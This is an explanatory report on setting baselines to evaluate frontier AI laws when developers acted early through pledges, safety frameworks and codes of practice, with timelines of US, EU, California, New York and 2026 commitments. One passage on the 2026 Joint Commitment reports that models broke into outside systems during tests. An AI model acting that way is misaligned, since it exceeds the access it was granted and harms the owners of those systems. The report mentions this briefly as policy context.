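# Setting a baseline for AI regulation when developers changed their behavior before the law applied

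## What a baseline is and how early action distorts it

An evaluation of a law compares conduct under the law with other conduct, called the baseline, and counts the difference as the law's effect. For most laws, evaluators take the baseline from the period just before the law became binding. This is risky for laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because the companies that develop these models published safety policies, made pledges to governments and signed a code of practice before any regulator could enforce binding duties on them. Their conduct just before enforcement may therefore already reflect the law. An evaluator who treats that conduct as unaffected could miss most of what the law did, but crediting the law with all the early changes could be just as wrong.

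### Baseline and counterfactual

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the regulation. Evaluators call that world the counterfactual. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's handbook on evaluating public policy, defines a policy's impact as whatever would not have happened without it. Because nobody can observe the counterfactual, evaluators use a baseline in its place, such as last year's figures, a forecast, or the conduct of firms that the law does not cover. The baseline is useful only to the extent that it resembles the counterfactual.

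The recent past is the easiest stand-in for a world without the policy, but it is often a poor one because technology, markets and other policies keep changing whether or not a legislature acts. EPA therefore stresses that comparing the world with and without a policy differs from comparing the world before and after it. *Baselines*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, gives the example of an industrial accident that prompts other companies to inspect their own plants and fix the problems they find. Those repairs belong in the baseline for any later safety rule, even though plant safety would improve sharply just before the rule.

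Evaluators can also go wrong by assuming that nothing would have improved without the law. The same brief criticizes a 1997 EPA study of the Clean Air Act, which projected worse air than Bombay's in six American metropolitan areas without the Act. EPA estimated the Act's benefits at $6 trillion to $50 trillion. The Mercatus Center thinks the true figure was much lower because the study ignored other possible causes of cleaner air.

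### The same rise, measured from two dates

Suppose a hundred firms in one country develop AI models. At first, when nobody expects a law, 20 of them pay outside testers to look for dangerous capabilities before each release. The government then proposes a law that would require such tests. The day before the requirement applies, 70 firms commission them, and a year later 80 do. The share of firms using outside testers has risen by 60 percentage points, and 50 of those points came before the law applied.

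A before-and-after comparison subtracts the earlier figure from the later one. The difference is 10 points if the earlier figure comes from just before the law applied, and 60 if it comes from before anyone expected the law. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)* puts this design among the weakest for attributing a change to a policy, whichever date the evaluator picks, because other things may have changed in between.

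Evaluators use difference-in-differences to try to remove changes that the law did not cause. They find a group that the law does not cover, measure how much its conduct changed over the same period, and subtract that change from the change among the regulated firms. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, the average in both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels. In the invented case, suppose that a hundred similar firms work in another country with no such law.

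| Share of firms that commission outside tests | Before anyone expects the law | Eve of application | One year after application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms the law covers | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| Firms in the other country | 20% | 35% | 35% |

With a baseline just before the law applied, the covered firms gained 10 points and the foreign firms gained none, so the estimated effect is 10 points, the same as when the covered firms are measured alone. With the earliest column as the baseline, the covered firms gained 60 points and the foreign firms gained 15, so the estimate is 45. A comparison group can remove the influence of causes that affect both groups, but it cannot recover an effect already included in the baseline.

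Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) show in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* that, under their assumptions, the estimate equals the true effect minus the anticipatory effect, which is the change that the decision to legislate had already produced before the law applied. In the table, if the covered firms would otherwise have followed the foreign ones to 35%, the law's effect a year after application is 80 minus 35, or 45 points. Just before application, the prospect of the law had already added 70 minus 35, or 35 points. The estimate is therefore 45 minus 35, which gives the misleading 10 points.

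Suppose instead that a model from one of the covered firms caused a serious accident, that domestic customers began to demand outside tests, and that the practice would have reached 70% and stayed there even without a law. The counterfactual a year after application is then 70%, and the correct estimate is 10 points. The 45-point estimate is wrong in this case because the foreign firms had no such accident, so the trends were never parallel. The table is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs evidence from outside it to know which one happened.

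Whether the practice would have stayed at 70% without the law also matters. If the share would have drifted back to 50% because customers lost interest, the law's effect is 30 points, even though it caused none of the early rise. Part of a law's effect may be to sustain practices that firms began for their own reasons, which a before-and-after comparison will not detect.

Real estimates also depend on the starting date. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, report two later studies of EPA's 1998 Cluster Rule on pollution from pulp and paper mills. Gray and Shadbegian found that the mills' chloroform releases had fallen by 99%, with much of the drop in the 1990s, before the rule took effect. EPA researchers found that the agency had overestimated the rule's capital cost by between 30% and 100%, depending on the baseline year.

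### The stages of a law

Companies can act early because a law reaches them in stages, often years apart, and each stage changes something different for them.

A proposal gives a company a text to plan around, but that text may change substantially or never become law. For this reason, EPA tells its analysts to keep rules that are only proposed out of their main baseline. In the invented case, a cautious firm might use this period to find out which testers exist and what they charge. Political agreement, when the negotiating parties settle the substance, removes most of the doubt about whether a law is coming. Adoption, the formal vote, fixes the wording, so the firm can then arrange the exact tests the law will require.

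Entry into force makes the text part of the legal order and starts the countdown to its later deadlines. Regulators may begin to hire staff and write guidance, but companies often have no duties yet. Those duties take effect on the application date, and from then on a firm that releases a model without outside tests breaks the law. The regulator may still have no power to investigate or penalize breaches until the enforcement date, and some firms will wait until then to comply. The last 10 points in the invented case could come from firms that ignored the application date and changed their behavior only when a fine became possible, so an evaluation can miss effects by stopping too early as well as by starting too late.

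The gaps between the stages can be long. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions were due to take effect over the following three years.

The most important date for a baseline is the announcement date, the day on which developers could first reasonably expect a particular law. This date is not tied to any one legislative stage. It may be the day of the proposal, or earlier if a government has signaled its plans clearly, or as late as political agreement if most people thought the proposal would fail. The anticipatory effect is the change in conduct before the application date that comes from expecting the law, so it cannot begin before the announcement date.

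Firms sometimes act before a policy is certain. Piccininni and colleagues cite Peng's study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes. When Pennsylvania applied to expand Medicaid, insurers there appear to have changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the plan, probably because the state had applied before their rates were due. A firm in the invented case could face a similar timing problem if testers have a waiting list of several months.

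But firms don't always act early, and an evaluator who assumes they did may be wrong. Fraas and Egorenkov studied five American industries facing new rules on toxic air emissions, in the period between each final rule's publication and its compliance date. Printing plants and pulp and paper mills made important cuts in that period, while oil refineries, drug manufacturers and makers of wood furniture achieved little or no additional reduction.

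### Why firms act before they must

Anticipatory compliance means doing what a law will require before it applies, specifically because the firm expects the law. If all 50 early points in the invented case are anticipatory compliance, they are effects of the law, just like the 10 that came later, and the baseline is 20%.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a firm to make, whatever the firm's motive. It can therefore overlap with early compliance. A firm that promises outside tests because it expects the law is making a voluntary commitment and also complying early. If it makes the same promise to win over customers or reassure its own staff, the promise belongs in the baseline, though the press release may well be worded the same way in both cases.

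Decades of argument about one environmental program suggest how hard it can be to tell what caused a change in companies' behavior. In the early 1990s, the EPA's 33/50 Program invited companies to voluntarily cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. According to Fraas and Egorenkov, some studies found that participating firms achieved the expected cuts. Gamper-Rabindran attributed a significant share of the reductions to a mandatory phase-out of two of the chemicals rather than to the voluntary program. Vidovic and Khanna concluded that the participants would have made the cuts even without the program.

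Lawmakers sometimes take what the better firms already do and make it a duty for everyone. For toxic air emissions, for example, American law requires EPA to base its standards on the average level of control at the best-performing 12% of plants in an industry. A close match between early conduct and the later legal text is therefore weak evidence that firms anticipated the law, because lawmakers may have copied the firms. In the invented case, the 20 firms that commissioned tests at the start cannot have been responding to a law that nobody expected, even if the law later describes their procedure word for word. The UK government's guidance lists the consolidation of existing best practice among the circumstances that make an impact evaluation less feasible. Such a law can still change a good deal at firms that lag behind, but the firms it was modeled on will show little change.

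An early rise may also be due to a different law. In March 2005 EPA finalized a rule on sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants, and five days later a rule on mercury. The equipment that plants needed for the earlier rule also captured mercury, so EPA included those reductions in the mercury rule's baseline, which made that rule's own estimated effect much smaller. If the firms in the invented case also sold into a third country that already required outside tests, some of their 50 points would be due to that country's law.

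### When early action makes a law look stronger

Early action can also make the law's effect look larger than it is. Suppose the firms in the invented case respond to the coming law by cutting back on tests. They may see no point in paying for tests under their own procedures when they will soon have to rebuild those procedures to the law's specification, or they may want to release models before the law makes release more expensive. The share that commissions tests falls from 20% to 5% just before the law applies, then climbs to 80%. If the share would have stayed at 20% without the law, the true effect is 60 percentage points, but a comparison that starts at application yields 75. The formula from Piccininni and colleagues also covers this case. The anticipatory effect is now minus 15, and subtracting a negative number makes the estimate too large.

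Early action can distort counts of product launches in the same way. If the hundred firms normally release 40 models a quarter between them, they might move 15 releases forward by a few weeks, so that 55 come out in the last quarter before the duty binds and 25 in the next. The total for the half-year is still the usual 80, but anyone comparing only those two quarters would see a fall of 30 and could wrongly conclude that the law is reducing the number of new products.

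Other firms may try to stay out of the law's reach. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) observed that companies were starting to adjust to the AI Act before it had taken full effect, and described ways a firm might escape the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption or avoid a category with heavier scrutiny. They call this "avoision" because it falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It can distort a count of firms even if no firm changes its practices. Suppose 70 of 100 firms commission outside tests. If 10 of the other 30 arrange their business so that the law no longer covers them, the share of covered firms that commission tests rises from 70% to about 78% (70 of 90).

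These responses can also cancel each other out. If 15 firms start outside testing ahead of the law while 15 of the original 20 drop it to release sooner, the share of firms that test is still 20% just before the law applies. An evaluator could easily conclude that no firm had reacted to the coming law, when 30 had.

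## Dating the pledges and the laws

In the invented case, a hundred firms either prepared for one government's proposed law or didn't. But between 2021 and 2026, frontier developers faced a European law, two American state laws, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and a presidential order that the next president revoked. They also made half a dozen sets of promises to governments and the public. For each of these, an evaluator needs to know the date, which companies it covered, what they had to do, and what could happen if they didn't.

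### The White House commitments

AI companies made their first major promises to a government on July 21, 2023. The White House announced that day that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments (WilmerHale, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to join, after launching Apple Intelligence.

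*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes what the companies promised. On product safety, they would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), and would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. On security, they would protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. The other four commitments concerned public trust. The companies would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

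A company's pledges could take effect later than the day it signed them. The July text's commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than those already released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so they applied to no released model on the day of the announcement. The September text instead covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one, which brought in companies well behind the frontier. Under either text, someone has to decide which later release was the first one covered. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it was "overall more powerful" than GPT-4. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments, so there is no official ruling on such questions.

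The end date of the commitments is even harder to determine. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* states that the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Nobody specified which country's regulations would count, or who would judge whether the issues were the same. European duties on model testing and cybersecurity began to apply in August 2025, and California's law on frontier models in January 2026, but neither requires anyone to work on climate change, which the commitments also cover. An evaluator can enter a start date but should leave the end date open.

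The White House also described the commitments as a step toward a legal regime for generative AI. The companies therefore knew in July 2023 that the administration wanted some kind of rules, but they had no specific federal law to prepare for. The closest equivalent was an executive order President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but the voluntary commitments remained in place because, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody rescinded them.

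### The first safety frameworks and the Seoul deadline

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for and managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards as models' capabilities became more dangerous, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published the second, a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, on December 18, 2023. OpenAI would rate each model from low to critical in four areas of risk and release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind published the third, its Frontier Safety Framework, on May 17, 2024.

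These dates are easy to misread. OpenAI announced its preparedness team and promised a policy of this kind on October 26, the week before a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, for which the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The framework itself appeared ten days after European negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act, so it could be mistaken for a response to that deal. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 but planned to have it fully in operation only by early 2025. Someone who counts written policies would therefore date the company's change to May 2024, while someone who counts tests might date it more than half a year later.

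At the next summit, in Seoul on May 21, 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt such frameworks. The group was much more international than the White House's. It included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. A few more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

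In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, each company pledged to assess the risks of its models before and during training and before release. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. Companies would also assign responsibility for this work internally and tell the public how they were carrying it out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

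Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul text set a deadline. Each company was to publish a framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted on February 10 and 11, 2025. No one could fine a company for missing the deadline, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks that February. A count of published frameworks therefore jumps about six months before the European duties on models applied and eleven months before California's.

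### The AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, but that date is a poor choice for when its rules on frontier models were announced, because the proposal contained no such rules. The Commission had planned to regulate AI by its use, with strict duties for systems that screen job applicants, for example, and none for spam filters. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how the rules on frontier models were added. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for those rules, so his account is a participant's.

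In August 2021 the institute and others warned the Commission that the draft did not address general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of different uses. That November the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, suggested treating these models separately. France took up the idea in 2022, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed on some duties for providers. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to propose a tiered regime for what it called foundation models, and the White House commitments came about five weeks later. Negotiators settled the final structure on December 8, 2023. The announcement date for these duties could fall anywhere in this period, depending on how clear a signal developers needed.

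The Council adopted the Act on May 21, 2024, the same day as the Seoul commitments, and it entered into force on August 1. Its first prohibitions applied from February 2, 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models followed on August 2, 2025. Providers must now keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free and open-source models have to do only the last two, unless the model poses "systemic risk," which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

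The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later, on August 2, 2026. It can now request information, evaluate models, demand changes, have a model taken off the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so a company can be under the law for one model and in a grace period for another. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, got no extra time, but the company's older models did. For studies of particular models, the model's release date matters more than any date in the company's history. A developer could also have gained two years by releasing a model slightly early. In the data, this would look much like the bunched product launches in the invented case.

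The duties on high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring or built into regulated products, have been delayed. They were to apply from August 2, 2026 for most such uses and a year later for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. An evaluator who relies on the Act as first published would look for effects of the high-risk duties before they applied. Some companies could also have slowed their preparations before July 2026 because they expected a delay.

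### The AI Pact

Before most of the Act's duties applied, the Commission invited companies to start early. More than a hundred companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the pledges of its AI Pact on September 25, 2024. Meta and Apple were not among the first signatories. Each company agreed to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI and working toward compliance with the Act, to identify which of its systems were likely to count as high-risk, and to improve its staff's understanding of AI. Companies could choose further pledges from a list, and the Commission set no penalties for breaking any of them.

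An evaluator usually has to infer whether companies that acted early had a law in mind, but the Pact was a voluntary commitment whose stated purpose was to comply with the Act before it applied. It is therefore hard to argue that its signatories were ignoring the Act. It is still unclear how much they would have done without it, since a large company might well train its staff in AI for its own reasons. The Pact is also less informative about frontier models than its list of signatories suggests. Two of the three core pledges concerned high-risk systems or general staff knowledge, and the high-risk deadlines later slipped by 12 to 16 months.

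### The Code of Practice

The AI Act describes the duties of model providers in general terms. For instance, it requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify which tests are enough. Legislators left that detail to a Code of Practice. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, organized independent experts to write it. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part, according to Uuk. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final version on July 10, 2025, just over three weeks before the duties applied. Companies could therefore see roughly what Europe would expect about nine months before the duties took effect, and could lobby to change it.

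Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are meant for all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter contains a standard form on which a provider records how it built a model, what the model is for and how much computing power and energy it used. In the copyright chapter, providers agree, among other things, to follow website owners' machine-readable instructions about automated collection of their content.

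The safety and security chapter, the most important one for frontier AI, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. They examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. They decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept. Before releasing a model, they report its risks and safeguards to the AI Office and involve independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies. They also report serious incidents within set periods. Much of this resembles frameworks that companies had already published, so a match between the Code and an earlier policy is weak evidence that the company was anticipating regulation.

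More than twenty companies signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on July 18, 2025, that Meta would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Signing the Code gives a provider a recognized way to show that it complies, at least until European standards bodies produce formal standards. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed in August 2025 that the Code was adequate for this purpose. When a provider has signed, the Commission can concentrate on whether it follows the Code, and takes its commitments into account when setting a fine. A provider that hasn't signed has to demonstrate compliance by other means and can expect more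 questions. This applies to Meta for the whole Code and to xAI for the parts on transparency and copyright.

The Code is a hybrid because companies can choose whether to sign it, but the duties behind it are mandatory. Meta refused to sign but remained subject to all its duties under the Act, so it cannot serve as an unregulated comparison for the signatories. Comparing them could at best show whether the Code's more detailed route leads to different conduct. If Kaplan was right that parts of the Code exceed the Act, signatories took on those parts voluntarily, and an evaluator should record them separately from the legal minimum.

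For the first year, providers that ignored the duties were breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine them or use its other powers. The AI Office told signatories that if they did not fulfill every commitment immediately after signing, it would treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply fully. It also set up and chaired a taskforce of signatories to work through practical problems. The office was still growing, and had more than 125 staff by July 2026.

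The safest approach is to record August 2025 to August 2026 as a separate period, because that year fits neither "before" nor "after".

### California and New York

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write safety protocols, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue them if their models caused great harm. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

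A vetoed bill still belongs in the record. Between its passage and the veto, developers had good reason to think it might soon apply to them, and a cautious one could have started drafting a safety protocol or looking for an auditor. Any such work would be an anticipatory effect of the bill, even though it never became law. If the developer kept the protocol, it would be part of the baseline for the next law.

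Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it applied from January 1, 2026. It mainly requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. By the time the law applied, Anthropic had been publishing a framework for more than two years.

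New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it is due to apply from January 1, 2027. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies had some reason to doubt that state laws would survive. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that members of Congress had tried to override state AI rules. A developer that expected such an attempt to succeed might have delayed its preparations even after the governor signed.

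### The promises of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document on the safety of frontier models. Several of the companies had recently admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its own title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Because it has two names, it could easily be entered twice by mistake.

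The companies agreed to four layers of control, whose wording Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length. First, they would monitor what their models can do and how well the models follow their developers' intentions, both in training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. This layer includes making sure that models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". Duball prints "in intended ways", which is a reason to check secondhand quotations against the document. Second, an internal team would verify that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator would do the same. Fourth, an independent committee of the board would receive reports from all of them and see that someone fixes any problems.

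The Joint Commitment created no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the signatories acknowledged in its last paragraph that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. More than 30 people attended the dinner with Trump, according to the same report, and six of them signed for their companies. Microsoft, which develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign.

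The September text had no dates. The White House published some on December 3, 2026, after a meeting with the companies, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which is the better description for a column on penalties. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline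 before any auditing has taken place.

The Dumfries House Principles are even vaguer. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, led confidential talks on a text that autumn. It published ten principles on December 4. Among other things, they hold that AI should serve people and the environment, that it should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that caution at the frontier is common sense, and that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes one of the practical points under these headings, which is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about their health, schooling or legal rights.

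It is not entirely clear who agreed to the Dumfries House principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only "participants" from these companies and Amazon, and says the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system. It is safer to record "participants" and name no signatories. Few of the principles are specific enough for anyone to observe compliance, so they will matter less to a baseline than the Joint Commitment's auditors and committees.

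### The record as a whole

The table leaves out bills that no legislature had passed by December 2026, apart from early stages of laws that did pass.

| Date | Event | Who it covered | Promise or requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 21, 2021 | Commission proposes AI Act | Nobody yet | Duties by use, none specific to general-purpose models | None yet |
| Jun 2023 | European Parliament backs rules for foundation models | Nobody yet | Tiered duties for model providers | None yet |
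| Jul 21, 2023 | White House commitments | 7 companies | Eight pledges on safety, security and trust | None |
| Sep 12, 2023 | Second White House round | 8 more companies | Same pledges, wider scope | None |
| Sep 19, 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Safeguards that rise with capabilities | None |
| Oct 30, 2023 | US executive order, revoked Jan 20, 2025 | Developers of the largest models | Reports on training and tests | Those of the Defense Production Act |
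| Dec 8, 2023 | Political agreement on AI Act | Nobody yet | Substance of the model duties | None yet |
| Dec 18, 2023 | Preparedness Framework (beta) | OpenAI | Risk ratings that limit release | None |
| May 17, 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Tests for dangerous capability levels | None |
| May 21, 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies, more later | A published framework by Feb 2025 | None |
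| May 21, 2024 | Council adopts AI Act | Nobody yet | Final content of the Act | None yet |
| Jul 2024 | Apple joins White House commitments | Apple | Same eight pledges | None |
| Aug 1, 2024 | AI Act enters into force | Nobody yet | Start of the countdown to its duties | None yet |
| Sep 25, 2024 | AI Pact | Over 100 companies | Early preparation for the AI Act | None |
| Sep 29, 2024 | Veto of SB 1047 | Nobody | Protocols, shutdown ability, audits | Never applied |
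| Feb 10–11, 2025 | Paris summit | Seoul signatories | Deadline for frameworks | None |
| Jul 10, 2025 | Code of Practice | Providers that sign | Detailed route to compliance | Only through the AI Act |
| Aug 2, 2025 | AI Act's model duties apply | Providers of new general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, and testing for the riskiest models | No fines for a year |
| Sep 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Nobody yet | Published frameworks | None yet |
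| Dec 2025 | Hochul signs RAISE Act | Nobody yet | Safety frameworks, incident reports | None yet |
| Jan 1, 2026 | SB 53 applies | Frontier developers | Published frameworks, among other duties | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Jul 27, 2026 | EU postpones high-risk duties | Providers and users of high-risk systems | New dates: Dec 2, 2027 and Aug 2, 2028 | None until then |
| Aug 2, 2026 | Commission can enforce model duties | Providers of general-purpose models | Same duties as in Aug 2025 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
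| Sep 29, 2026 | Joint Commitment | 6 companies | Four layers of controls and audits | None |
| Dec 4, 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Participants, no official list of signatories | Ten general principles | None |
| Dec 31, 2026 and Jan 31, 2027 | Joint Commitment deadlines | Same 6 companies | Teams and auditors, then standards and board review | None |
| Jan 1, 2027 | RAISE Act due to apply | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
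| Aug 2, 2027 | End of grace period for older models | Providers of models released before Aug 2, 2025 | AI Act's model duties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

No single date in this record separates an unregulated period from a regulated one. The relevant dates differ by practice, so an evaluator has to pick the practice first. For publishing a safety framework, they run from Anthropic's own decision in September 2023 through the Seoul deadline and the European duties to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Outside audits have a different set of dates, with the Joint Commitment near the end.

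Some events also fall so close together that their effects are nearly impossible to separate by timing. The Seoul commitments and the Council's vote happened on the same day. The last day before the RAISE Act applies, which a study might use as its baseline, is December 31, 2026. By then, six of the largest developers are supposed to have new safety teams and auditors in place because of a promise to the White House.

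Nor is there a group of leading developers that stayed out of everything and could serve as a clean comparison:

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Code of Practice, 2025 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | All | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | All | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety and security only | Yes |
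| Mistral AI | No | Yes | All | No |

Meta turned down the Code but signed the Joint Commitment, while Microsoft did the reverse. Every company in the table made the Seoul commitments, so all of them had promised to publish a framework before the first European duties on models applied.

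## Measuring what developers did, as distinct from what they promised

Many entries in the record of pledges and laws are promises, and a promise changes the baseline only if the company then acted differently. The weakest evidence that it did is the promise itself. Stronger evidence is a promise specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company kept it, and the strongest is direct observation of the company carrying out the practice.

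What a company promises and what it does can differ widely. xAI made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. The paper also reports that the model exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and that the final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. An evaluator who counted promises would record xAI as committed throughout. Reading the frameworks would show that a specific commitment became vague within six months, and checking the July release would show that xAI had not followed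 a practice it promised.

Even counting published documents takes care. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks from 12 companies and named six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised one but had not published it. IBM and Samsung, which also made the promise in Seoul, appear on neither list.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

Practice is the hardest level to observe. In the most direct attempt so far, Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator quotes a pledge, such as limiting access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. The researchers then searched for documents the 16 signatories had published by December 31, 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analyses. A company got a point if its documents showed it did what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored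 all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 363 of them (75.6%), and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

That 17% average counts Palantir as one of the zeros, but Palantir has full marks in the detailed score table, which would raise the average to 23%. Three answers about one company change the average by six percentage points, so anyone who reuses this work should check and use the individual answers rather than rely on the averages.

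Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make neither passed automatically. All 16 got credit for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 also reported what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell their products.

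More importantly for a baseline, nobody applied these indicators before the pledges. OpenAI could have scored 83% whether it adopted all 25 practices because of its promise or already had them in 2022. At least some of the practices are older than the pledge. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, which got full marks for red-teaming, had described its open-ended red-teaming in 2022. In the invented case, this is like knowing that 70% of firms commission outside tests but not that only 20% used to.

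Comparing early and late signatories does not show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fit the pledges better. The study also has no comparison group of companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include reports on what companies did differently because of them.

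### Missing disclosure and missing practice

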